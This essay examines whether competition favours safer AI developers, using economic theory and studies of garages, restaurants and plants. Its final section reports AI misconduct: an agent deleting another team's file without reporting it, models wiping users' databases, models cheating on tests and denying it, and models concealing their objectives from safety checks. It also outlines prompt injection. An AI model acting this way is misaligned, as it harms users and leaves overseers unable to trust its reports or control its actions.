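# Does market competition favor safer AI developers or merely more capable ones?

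## How a market selects among firms

Market selection is the process by which firms with some traits gain more customers or money, or survive more often, than firms without them. A trait is a lasting feature of a firm that might affect these outcomes, such as low prices or careful testing. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence compete hard and differ in how much they do to prevent harm, and some of their own leaders call the product dangerous. If the more careful companies grow faster, competition will make the industry safer over time without anyone ordering it to. But if companies grow only because their models are more capable, cheaper or better liked, competition will either leave safety unchanged or reduce it.

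People in the industry hold two opposite expectations about whether the market rewards safety. The first is that safety pays because customers want AI they can trust. A bank that gives a model access to its accounts could lose a lot if the model misbehaves, so it might well pay extra for a supplier that tests thoroughly. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes Amodei, the president of the developer Anthropic, as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, her brother Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, described the company's aim as a "race to the top", in which a firm builds carefully, succeeds commercially and so forces its rivals to compete on safety.

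The second expectation is that careful firms fall behind because safety takes time and money. Testing requires staff and computing power, safeguards sometimes block paying customers' honest requests, and a developer earns nothing from a model it holds back while a rival sells its own. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed the start of training for a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protections against theft, and that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Dario Amodei acknowledges the danger in the same essay, where he writes of a commercial "race to the bottom". His critic Karpf (2026) agrees with him on that point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and goes further, arguing that a handful of unencumbered companies racing for market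 share and investors' cash is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

None of this is evidence yet, because Anthropic gains if customers believe that safety and good business go together, and lawyers list even unlikely risks in a share prospectus.

There are only a few main developers. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021 (Fortune, *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI*, 2023). OpenAI makes ChatGPT and has a nonprofit foundation in its corporate structure. Google makes the Gemini models and earns most of its revenue from advertising. SpaceX's AI division makes the Grok models. Chinese open-weight labs, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish their models' trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the models.

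Some of these companies have unusual charters. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to value the shares less. A charter sets out who may give orders and what they must weigh, but it does not show how well anyone tests the company's models.

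### Alchian's argument

The economist Armen Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), explained how selection can shape an industry even if nobody in it knows which decisions are right. Economists at the time were arguing over whether businessmen really make the calculations that textbooks ascribe to them. Alchian thought the argument was irrelevant, partly because of his work for RAND, the American military research organization, where he tested the equations that contractors used to predict the labor needed to build airplanes. Levallois (2008) reports in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, a history of Alchian's article, that the predictions for a run of 1,000 airplanes were off by 25 percent on average. If two plans differ by less than the forecast error, nobody has an objective basis for preferring one of them.

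Alchian first shows that "maximize profits" gives a firm no guidance under uncertainty. Suppose a developer can release a model today or spend three more months testing it. Each choice has a range of possible outcomes with different likelihoods, and the two ranges overlap. An early release might bring a very large gain or a ruinous accident, while a later one promises a lower average return within a narrower range. Alchian calls it nonsensical to ask which of two such choices is the maximum. A firm can prefer one to the other, but it is then choosing by its appetite for risk rather than by maximizing profit. Some firm will turn out to have earned the most, but this is known only afterward, so it can't guide the choice.

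His second step replaces the goal with a test of whether a firm realizes a positive profit, whatever reasoning or motive produced it. He writes that "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear." One developer may test its models out of conscience, another from fear of lawsuits, and a third because its engineers enjoy the work. If the testing has the same effect on revenue and cost for all three, their motives make no difference to their survival.

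AI developers fit this test loosely, because a firm can keep operating at a loss as long as someone else funds it. Milton Friedman, who took up Alchian's argument, acknowledged that a business that keeps losing resources can survive only if it receives more from outside, in a passage quoted by Manne and Zywicki (2014) in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*. Outside money is plentiful in this industry. Anthropic went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing capacity, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It was in no danger of closing, with $131 billion in funds on hand according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. For now, investors as well as customers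 influence which developers survive.

Third, profits go to firms that do better than their actual competitors, however far from perfect they are. Alchian compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. For example, Anthropic's revenue rose by about 45 percent in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz still judged that it had struggled relative to OpenAI and others.

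Even if customers favor safer developers, market selection sets no minimum standard of safety. Customers can choose only among the developers on offer, so a firm that is slightly less careless than its rivals would get the full benefit of that preference.

### The travelers and the coin-tossers

Alchian illustrates the argument with an example in which no one has foresight. Thousands of travelers set out from Chicago, each choosing a road at random. Only one road has gasoline stations. Soon the only travelers still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might call them wise or efficient, though they were only lucky. An economist who knows where the stations are can predict where the traffic will be without knowing what the travelers were thinking. If the gasoline then moves to another road, the travelers stranded there can drive on, and the pattern of traffic changes although no traveler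 has changed course.

The AI market favors developers that offer what customers and investors currently pay for. A new law or a public disaster could change what they pay for. Karpf makes the related point that regulations shape market incentives, rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. A finding that the market favored one kind of developer in 2026 therefore reflects both the developers and what customers and investors paid for that year.

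Alchian takes his second example, about long survival, from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins against each other, once a second, eight hours a day. A pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. Half of the million pairs finish after two tosses, but Alchian says that a hundred-odd will still be playing after ten years and, if the players leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so after a thousand.

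For a fair coin, the chance that a pair has not yet drawn level after *N* tosses is close to √(2/(π*N*)). That leaves about 4,700 pairs at the end of the first day, roughly 80 after ten years of daily play and about 8 after a thousand years, a little under Alchian's figures but of the same order. Alchian does not mention that doubling the number of tosses cuts the survivors only by a factor of √2, so a pair that has lasted ten years has about a 71 percent chance of lasting ten more. A pair one minute into the game is far less likely to play for another ten years. In a contest of pure luck, then, a long record predicts further survival even though it is not evidence of skill.

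Alchian concludes that nobody can infer merit from a firm's long survival without knowing how many firms started and the size, risk and frequency of their bets. The record of AI developers is thin on all these counts. A few companies lead, many others have tried, and each leader has staked its position on a small number of very expensive models. If every release were a fair coin toss, one developer in thirty-two would win five in a row.

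Other economists, such as Manne and Zywicki, who build on Alchian, read survival more generously. They hold that "a firm's very existence is some evidence of its relative efficiency", and that regulators should hesitate before discouraging what successful firms do. The two readings are partly compatible. Survival is informative when thousands of firms face thousands of small tests, because luck averages out, but Borel's warning carries more weight when half a dozen firms face a few enormous ones. Even a sound inference from survival would show only that a firm is efficient at earning money, and a developer can do that well and still be careless about harm to strangers.

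### Adoption and adaptation

Alchian describes two ways an industry can change. In the first, which he calls adoption (not in the sense of customers taking up a product), the market keeps the firms that already fit and drops the rest. He compares this to plants that "grow" toward the sunny side of a building. Leaves that happen to get more sun grow faster, so the plant appears to have sought the light even though it has no aims.

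Selection can change an industry's average behavior even if no firm changes its own. Suppose wages rise and every businessman truthfully reports on a questionnaire that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already used less labor per unit of capital now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive and the average firm comes to use less labor. Similarly, every AI developer might truthfully say that commercial pressure has never altered its testing, while the industry's average level of care rose or fell because some developers grew and others shrank. Asking them about their motives therefore cannot settle whether competition favors safer developers.

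The second way is adaptation, in which firms change themselves, partly by imitation. Managers who cannot calculate the best course copy what thriving firms have in common. Alchian thinks that many business conventions, such as standard price markups, began like this. Copying also relieves managers of the need to decide, since a mistake that everybody makes is easier to excuse. But the copier may pick a feature that had nothing to do with the success. A rival studying a prosperous and careful developer has to guess whether it prospered because of its care, the quality of its models or its sales team. Copies are also imperfect, and occasionally an imperfection turns out to be an improvement that others copy.

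Firms also adapt by trial and error, but Alchian is much more doubtful about this method. It leads a firm to the best position only if the firm can tell whether each trial succeeded and can get there without first doing worse. He imagines a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can crawl to the top of the rock it is on, but it may have to go down first, or leap, to reach the top of the mound. If the surroundings change between trials, the firm cannot compare their results, and trial and error becomes a matter of survival or death. AI developers are close to that situation. If a company loosens its safeguards in March and gains customers in June, it and its rivals have usually launched new models in between, so it is hard to tell whether the looser safeguards brought in the customers.

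Alchian sums up his argument by comparing imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Levallois recounts that when the economist Edith Penrose challenged him, Alchian replied that the theory "stands independently of the biological analogy", which he had added because readers of a draft thought it would help. According to Levallois, Alchian's real model came from statistics. Just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following any single molecule, Alchian hoped to predict the character of an industry without following any single firm.

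The parallel with heredity is the weakest of the three. Levallois notes that later critics faulted Alchian for never saying what inside a firm carries its behavior from one year to the next, as genes do in an organism. This gap is serious for safety because if customers reward a developer for careful testing and the developer then drops the testing, the firm has benefited without careful testing becoming more common. This is why the definition of a trait includes the word "lasting". Whether developers keep their safety practices as they grow, whether rivals copy them, and how well Alchian's account fits other industries are all empirical questions.

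### What selection can favor

Market selection favors whatever is profitable under current conditions. A precaution against an accident that would happen in ten years, or that would hurt people who are neither buyers nor sellers, may be well worth taking and still add nothing to this year's revenue. Unless a law, an insurer or a worried customer makes the danger expensive for the firm today, the precaution only reduces its profit.

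A market can also select only among the kinds of firm that exist, so customers cannot reward a precaution that no developer takes. Alchian distinguishes the probability that a type of firm appears from the probability that it survives once it has appeared, and says that how common the type becomes depends on both. Suppose 10 of every 100 new developers are careful, and 60 percent of the careful ones survive, compared with 30 percent of the others. Careful developers are then twice as likely to survive, but they make up only 18 percent of the survivors (6 of 33). Someone who looked only at the survivors would wrongly conclude that the market punishes care.

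Finally, selection may reward bold firms over careful ones. Alchian observes that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky rather than to people who gather facts and reason from them. Suppose ten cautious firms each earn 5, while ten bold firms each have a one in five chance of earning 30 and otherwise lose 10. The bold firms do worse on average, losing 2 each. But there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of them wins its gamble and becomes the largest firm in the industry. On average, ten cautious firms and two bold ones end up in profit, so counting firms would suggest that caution works better, but managers looking for a policy to copy will probably look at the largest firm, which would make boldness seem better.

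Alchian meant care in business judgment, which differs from care about harm to others. The two overlap when a firm gambles by skipping safety tests.

### Safety and the things that resemble it

A developer may grow for reasons that are easy to mistake for safety, such as capability and popularity. *Capability* is how well a developer's models do the tasks customers want done. *Popularity* is how much users like a product or habitually use it, regardless of its quality or safety. A chatbot can be popular because it has a pleasant manner or because it was the first one on a user's phone.

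*Safety practice* is the testing, safeguards, security, delay and disclosure a developer uses to prevent harm. Dario Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend on how developers test their safeguards, how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something seems wrong. His list gives a fair idea of the range of safety practice, but it is not evidence that his own company does these things better than others.

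*Safety reputation* is what customers, investors and the public believe about a developer's safety practice, and it can differ from the practice itself. In September 2026, as both companies prepared to sell shares to the public, OpenAI warned users that the safeguards on its new Astra model might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic, which had long had the more cautious public image, was advertising 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60 percent fewer on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Those figures do not show that Anthropic had become less safe, because a filter that stops fewer legitimate questions may still catch just as many dangerous ones. But a customer choosing by reputation could not have known which company's safeguards worked better that month.

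*Trustworthiness* is whether a developer and its models behave as they should when nobody is checking. The hopeful expectation is that customers want it, but it is the hardest of these things to observe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behavior. Anthropic added that, as a result, it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, meaning how far they pursue the goals their developers intend. Customers have far less access to a model than the company that trained it. If even the developer may lose the ability to tell whether a model is trustworthy, customers have to choose on price, capability, habit and reputation, and the market can reward trustworthiness only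 through one of those.

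## What competition has rewarded in other industries

Alchian argued that profitable firms survive in a market, but he did not measure which traits those firms share. Later theorists worked out when selection would leave only the most profitable firms. Other economists used records from factories, garages and restaurants to find out which traits brought in customers or kept a business open. In a few of these industries, the trait was honesty or safety.

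### When the most profitable firms take over

Milton Friedman went further than Alchian, arguing that natural selection helps to justify the textbook assumption that firms maximize profits. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys attempts to prove this. Theorists first had to explain how more profitable firms displace less profitable ones. The economist Sidney Winter, partly in work with Richard Nelson, offered an explanation based on retained earnings, the profit a firm keeps instead of paying out to its owners. If firms expand by reinvesting this money, the most profitable firm grows fastest and eventually makes up nearly the whole industry.

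Suppose two firms start out the same size and reinvest everything they earn. If one earns 10 percent a year on its capital and the other earns 5 percent, the first will be (1.10/1.05)^*t* times as large as the second after *t* years. That is about 1.6 times after ten years and about ten times after fifty.

This works only if the first firm stays more profitable and uses its profit to expand. If the two firms swapped profit rates every year, neither would pull ahead. If the first firm paid half its profit to its owners, it would grow by 5 percent a year, the same as its rival. A careful AI developer could fail in either way, by cutting its testing once it has won customers or by earning good margins from a few cautious customers and never growing beyond them.

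Nelson and Winter also assumed that prices stay fixed and that every firm has access to the same technology. They recognized that the most profitable way of running a firm may change with market conditions. Blume and Easley examined this possibility in a 2002 model in which prices respond as firms grow. An expanding firm bids up the price of what it buys and pushes down the price of what it sells, so its growth changes every firm's profits, including its own. They found that if such an economy settles down, only profit maximizers remain. But it may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

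According to Blume and Easley, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that the policy that earns owners the most on average does not give the firm its best chance of survival. A firm that follows this policy pays out dividends, which caps its reserves, and a long enough run of bad luck will exhaust them. If the reserves can absorb four bad years in a row but not five, and each year has a one in four chance of being bad, any given stretch of five years has about a one in a thousand chance of ruining the firm. Over a long enough period, such a run is certain to occur. A firm that keeps more cash may survive longer while earning less for its owners.

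### Selection among investors

Firms can also raise money from outside investors, as the leading AI developers do. Blume and Easley point out that a badly run firm's survival then depends on that of the investors who misjudge it. If those investors lose their money, the firm eventually loses its funding.

Accurate investors do win in some models. Suppose people bet repeatedly on ventures that succeed 60 percent of the time. One investor puts 60 percent of her wealth on success and 40 percent on failure. Another is too optimistic and splits his wealth 80 to 20. The ratio of her wealth to his is multiplied by 60/80, or 0.75, when a venture succeeds and by 40/20, or 2, when one fails. Over many rounds, the ratio typically grows by a factor of 0.75^0.6 × 2^0.4, or about 1.11, per round. If they start equally rich, she will typically be nearly 190 times as rich as he is after fifty rounds.

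More generally, if success has probability *p* and the two investors put shares *a* and *b* of their wealth on it, the logarithm of their wealth ratio grows on average by

*p* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

per round. The first investor maximizes this by setting *a* equal to *p*, that is, by betting according to the true probability. Gamblers know this as the Kelly rule. Blume and Easley proved in 1992 that a similar rule wins in asset markets, where the investors' own bets determine the odds, provided the investor who follows it also saves at least as large a share of her wealth as anyone else.

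The strongest results apply to complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible event. If all investors are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs keep their wealth in the long run, whatever their taste for risk. The conclusion can fail if people can't trade on some events. Optimists may then push the price of an asset so high that accurate investors sensibly choose to save less and spend more, which leaves the optimists owning a growing share of the market.

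Markets for AI investments are far from complete. An investor who expects a careless developer to cause a disaster in ten years can't easily buy a security that would pay out if it happened. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that the people who judge such dangers best will end up with the most money to invest.

### Efficiency and demand in eleven industries

Economists had long found that more productive businesses grow faster and close less often, and many took this as evidence that markets select for efficiency. But most could not observe what each business charged, so they measured output by revenue, adjusted with a single price index for the whole industry. If two plants produce the same amount of concrete from the same inputs, and one charges 10 percent more because it has no rival nearby, that plant looks 10 percent more productive.

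Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson avoided this problem in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2005 working paper; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2008) by using census records that list quantities and revenue separately. They chose eleven American products that differ little from one maker to the next, such as white bread, gasoline and block ice, so differences in price probably do not reflect differences in quality. The sample has nearly 18,000 observations of plants, taken at five-year intervals between 1977 and 1997.

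The paper distinguishes *physical productivity*, the amount a plant makes from given inputs, from *revenue productivity*, the amount of money it takes in from them. In logarithms, revenue productivity equals physical productivity plus price. The two measures often rise together, but physically productive plants tended to charge less (a correlation of −0.54), presumably because they passed on some of their savings, while plants with high revenue productivity tended to charge slightly more (0.16).

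A simple model explains why the distinction matters for survival. Let δ be the extra value that buyers place on one plant's product, *w* the price of its inputs and ω its physical productivity, so that *w*/ω is its cost per unit. Its profitability index is

φ = δ − *w*/ω

and its profit is (φ − φ\*)²/4γ, where φ\* is the lowest index at which a plant can stay open and γ measures how different the plants' products seem to buyers. A plant whose costs are two dollars a unit higher than its rival's is just as profitable if buyers value its product two dollars more. The market cannot tell efficiency from appeal, because it acts only on the difference between value and cost.

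The cutoff φ\* also depends on the industry. It is lower where buyers find products hard to substitute, which helps weak producers keep their customers, and where entry is expensive, which keeps challengers out. By this logic, the high cost of training a leading AI model makes it easier for established developers to survive.

Foster and colleagues then had to measure demand for each plant's product. They couldn't simply compare prices with sales, because a popular plant may raise its price and still sell a lot, which makes buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are. So they used only the price differences that came from differences in physical productivity, which affect a plant's costs but not its popularity. This gave much more believable estimates. Among concrete plants, a 1 percent increase in price went with a fall of about 6 percent in the quantity sold, compared with less than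 1 percent in the simple comparison. They treated the differences in sales that price could not explain, including those due to local incomes, as differences in demand for each plant's product.

About 20 percent of plants closed between one census and the next. Foster and colleagues estimated that this risk was 1.0 percentage point lower, or roughly 19 percent, for a plant one standard deviation above average in physical productivity. It was 5.0 points lower, or about 15 percent, for a plant one standard deviation above average in demand. The effect of demand was the same after accounting for physical productivity.

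Differences in demand also lasted longer than differences in physical productivity. The year-to-year correlation was about 0.91 for a plant's demand and 0.79 for its physical productivity. After five years, a plant would typically keep about 62 percent of an advantage in demand but only 31 percent of an advantage in physical productivity. Winter's mechanism depends on traits lasting, which helps explain why demand mattered so much.

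These findings show that markets select on profitability, and that efficiency is only one part of it. They don't explain why buyers prefer some plants to others. The study measures demand as the part of a plant's sales that price doesn't explain, so it could include a good location, long relationships with buyers, slight differences in quality or a lack of local rivals. Similarly, we can't tell from an AI developer's revenue alone why customers chose it.

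### How weak selection can be

The same data show that selection may change an industry very little. Physical productivity in the eleven industries rose by about 5.1 percent every five years. Foster and colleagues divided this growth into the parts that came from improvements within plants, sales moving between surviving plants, and plants opening and closing.

Improvement within plants accounted for 3.5 to 3.8 of the 5.1 points, depending on the method. New plants replacing closed ones added about 1.3 points. Shifts in sales among surviving plants contributed almost nothing, between −0.1 and 0.3 points. On the whole, plants that started out more efficient than average did not gain market share from the others.

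This calculation weights products by revenue, and gasoline made up 79 percent of the revenue in the sample, so it mostly reflects oil refineries. The closure estimates mostly reflect concrete plants, which account for about two-thirds of the observations, but weighting by revenue changed those estimates little.

Weighted by revenue, new plants were about 10 percent more physically productive than established plants, but they charged about 5 percent less and faced weaker demand. A study based on revenue alone would have missed much of their advantage. New AI developers may also face weak demand if they are better than the leaders at something customers have not yet learned to look for.

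If safety practices responded to competition as efficiency did in these industries, customers switching between established AI developers would change the industry's average safety only slowly. Most of the change would come from developers altering their own practices and from newcomers replacing firms that close. AI has few developers and much faster growth, so each source's share of the change could be very different.

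### Vehicle emissions testing

Unlike efficiency, honesty may not benefit the firm that has it, as the market for vehicle emissions tests shows. New York State licenses private garages to check whether cars pollute too much. The garages also repair cars, and a driver whose car passes may come back for years of profitable work. One popular car at the time cost its owner over $2,200 a year in service and repairs, about half of which was the garage's gross margin.

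Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 New York garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could compete by being lenient but not by charging less. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Some of those cars had probably been scrapped, but garages with more rivals nearby were more likely to lose the customers they failed, which suggests that drivers were switching garages.

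To see whether competition made garages more lenient, the authors counted the rivals within 0.2 miles of each one and compared cars of the same make, model, age and mileage in the same area. Each additional rival raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so with one more rival, a little over 1 percent of the cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first rival appeared to have about three times the average effect.

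Pass rates might be higher in areas with many garages because the cars there are cleaner or the mechanics are better at repairs. Bennett and colleagues tested such explanations in several ways. In one test, they looked at facilities that inspect only their own organization's vehicles, such as a police department's or a university's, and so have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these facilities did not rise with the number of garages nearby.

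The rules differed for older and newer cars, which provided sharper evidence on whether competition led to cheating. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets several self-checks that the car needs time on the road to complete. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could take the test with two self-checks incomplete, while newer cars could have only one. This made it much easier to cheat by erasing the codes on older cars. An additional rival raised the older cars' pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points and had practically no effect on the newer cars. Cleaner local cars or more skilled local mechanics would not explain why the effect vanished at the 2001 model year.

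Garages in their first year responded to nearby rivals at least three times as strongly as established garages did. Many were struggling to stay open, and 40 percent of newcomers closed within a year. Owners of luxury cars, who switched garages less often, saw no increase in leniency. Both results fit the idea that garages bent the rules to win or keep customers who might go elsewhere.

The authors estimate that at least 39,000 tests over the four years would have ended in failure if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles. They warn that their results do not establish causation beyond doubt, since nobody assigned garages to locations at random. They measured how lenient garages were and which ones customers returned to, but not whether strict garages closed more often. The study is therefore good evidence that customers rewarded leniency and that garages responded, but weaker evidence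 that honest garages disappeared.

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, have similar incentives because the borrowers pay for the ratings. Bennett and colleagues cite research by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, who found that increased competition from a third major agency raised ratings and made them less informative to the investors who relied on them.

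Competition doesn't always have this effect. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that a market with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specializing in a niche, or if misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. New York's garages had less room to specialize, because the law fixed the price and drivers mainly wanted their cars to pass. AI developers can also compete on price, speed and capability, so they may feel less pressure to compete by loosening safeguards.

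### Restaurant hygiene

Unlike drivers who want their cars to pass inspection, diners want inspectors to be strict, but they can't see whether a restaurant's kitchen is dirty. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens, and within a month the county had voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results. From January 1998 inspectors issued a card with an A for scores of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants with lower scores received a card showing the number. The county had already been inspecting restaurants, but now customers could see the results from the street.

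In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) matched inspection records with quarterly revenue from sales tax data for 13,544 restaurants. They could compare restaurants that had grade cards with others that did not yet have them, because inspectors reached restaurants at different times and cities within the county made displaying the cards compulsory on different dates.

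Before restaurants displayed hygiene grade cards, their revenue did not respond to changes in their hygiene. Once display became compulsory, revenue was 5.7 percent higher than before the cards at A-grade restaurants, 0.7 percent higher at B-grade ones, and 1 percent lower at C-grade ones. An A was worth nearly $15,000 a year to an average restaurant. Diners had reason to care about hygiene all along, but they rewarded it only once they could see a grade.

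Requiring restaurants to display their grade cards seems to have mattered. In cities where display was voluntary, revenue at A-grade restaurants rose by 3.3 percent, and the authors could not detect a difference between grades. They suggest that diners had heard that every restaurant must show its card, and assumed a missing card meant the inspector hadn't come yet. A restaurant could therefore hide a poor grade without arousing suspicion. Voluntary safety disclosures by AI developers may have the same weakness if customers do not know what a missing report means.

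Inspection scores also rose, by an average of 4.4 points under compulsory display. But some of this improvement was probably not real, because the cards made a good grade valuable and so gave people a reason to inflate scores. After the cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Restaurants may have cleaned just enough to reach the threshold, but Jin and Leslie think it more likely that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short.

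The study's best-known result, that compulsory cards reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 percent, has not held up. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) used more complete hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the cards were introduced, so the return to normal levels of illness looked like an effect of the cards. They also found the same apparent benefit when they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading.

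The revenue findings, which rest on separate tax data, show that customers rewarded good grades, but it is much less clear whether diners became any safer. Similarly, evidence that customers prefer AI developers with good safety ratings would not show that the ratings had made anybody safer.

### What buyers can see and who bears the harm

Two factors account for much of the difference between these markets. The first is whether the trait is observable, meaning that buyers can check it before or soon after they buy. The second is whether a careless seller harms its own buyers or causes external harm, which falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller.

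| Market | Could buyers see the trait? | Who bore the harm? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions tests | Yes, the car passed or failed | Mostly other people breathing the air | Customers favored lenient garages |
| Credit ratings | Yes, the borrower saw its rating | Investors in the bonds | Ratings rose after a rival entered |
| Restaurant hygiene before the cards | Hardly at all | Diners | Cleaner restaurants earned no more |
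| Restaurant hygiene with compulsory cards | Partly, through the grade | Diners | A-grade restaurants gained revenue |

Making a trait more visible helps only if buyers want more of it. If each New York garage had posted a sign showing how often it failed cars, drivers with dirty engines would have known to avoid the strictest garages. Posting results, the remedy that worked on diners' choices in Los Angeles, could therefore have made matters worse in New York.

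Airlines fall between these cases. Passengers bear much of the harm from a crash, so they have good reason to want careful maintenance, but they cannot inspect an engine. They can check an airline's accident record, but crashes are so rare that they learn little from it. Suppose a careful airline averages one fatal crash per ten million flights, a careless one averages two, and each makes a million flights a year. After five years, there is a 47 percent chance that the careless airline has had more crashes and a 35 percent chance that the two have had the same number. In the remaining 18 percent of cases, the careful airline has had more, and passengers who choose the airline with fewer crashes would reward the careless one.

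The most serious AI accidents are also rare, and one developer's precautions can differ from each other on both questions. Customers notice at once when a safeguard blocks an honest request. But if someone uses a model to help attack a hospital's computers, the victims are the hospital and its patients. Safeguards against such misuse resemble strict emissions tests, because the paying customer feels the inconvenience while other people get most of the protection.

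Testing whether a model will delete a customer's files is closer to kitchen hygiene. The customer would suffer the loss, so they have good reason to pay for prevention, but they can't easily check how thoroughly the developer tested. A trustworthy outside grade could help. It would help the hospital less, unless the developer's customers cared about strangers or the law made them pay for the damage.

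## Deciding what counts as a safer developer

A developer can be careful about some harms but not others, so whether the market favors safer developers depends on the kind of safety. At least four kinds are worth separating. They differ in whether buyers can see them and in who gets hurt when they fail. These two factors also explained much of the difference between garages and restaurants.

### Four kinds of safety

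*Reliability* is whether a model does what its customer asked without damaging the customer's own work. In July 2026, programmers complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and whole databases without permission, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Someone who loses a database notices at once and can switch suppliers. Small failures are common enough for customers to learn from. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents from public complaints about AI agents, which are models that take actions such as running programs or using websites. It rates about a fifth of the incidents as significant or severe, but none are verified.

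Resistance to *prompt injection* also belongs under reliability. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that a customer's agent reads and follows them. The customer is usually the victim, but may not know how good the protection is until an attack succeeds.

*Misuse safeguards* stop users from getting a model's help with things like chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Like strict emissions tests, they inconvenience customers and mostly protect outsiders. Some customers still want strict safeguards. A bank, for instance, would be embarrassed if a stranger got bomb-making instructions from the chatbot on its website.

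*Agent conduct* is whether a model stays within its instructions and respects other people's property when it works unsupervised. In one test, an agent was asked to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It freed the requested space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it did not report the deletion.

Bad conduct of this kind is hard to notice because a successful cheat looks like finished work. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A customer who checks only whether new software passes its tests could mistake a cheating model for a more capable one and buy more of it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI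 discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, thinks something similar happens in training. If the scoring program misses a cheat, it rewards the model anyway and makes the cheat more likely next time.

*Precautions against large-scale harm* include protecting a model from theft, studying whether it could escape its developer's control, and withholding it if the findings are worrying. Buyers can hardly check any of this. They also have little reason to pay extra for it, because even though a catastrophe could harm them, one customer's choice of supplier barely changes the danger.

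| Kind of safety | Can buyers see it? | Who bears the harm? | What competition would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Often, after some use | Mostly the customer | Reward it, except where failures are rare |
| Misuse safeguards | They see refusals, not prevented attacks | Mostly outsiders | Reward fewer refusals more than better protection |
| Agent conduct | Rarely, if the cheat works | The customer, outsiders or both | Reward it only where someone catches the cheating |
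| Precautions against large-scale harm | Hardly at all | Potentially everyone | Reward it little |

The last column is a prediction based on other industries rather than a finding about AI. If it is right, competition could make models much less likely to delete their customers' files but do nothing to improve security against theft. People on both sides of the argument over whether safety is profitable could then cite real evidence.

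### Grading the company

Most public information about the safety of AI models comes from their developers' own tests, as Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) notes. Developers usually publish this information in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, covers tests for misuse, cheating, computer use and signs that the models pursue unintended goals. A system card can be detailed, but the developer chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to publish.

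In a safety framework, a developer promises to add particular protections, or to stop, if its AI reaches certain dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can judge the company against its framework, but the company can rewrite it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

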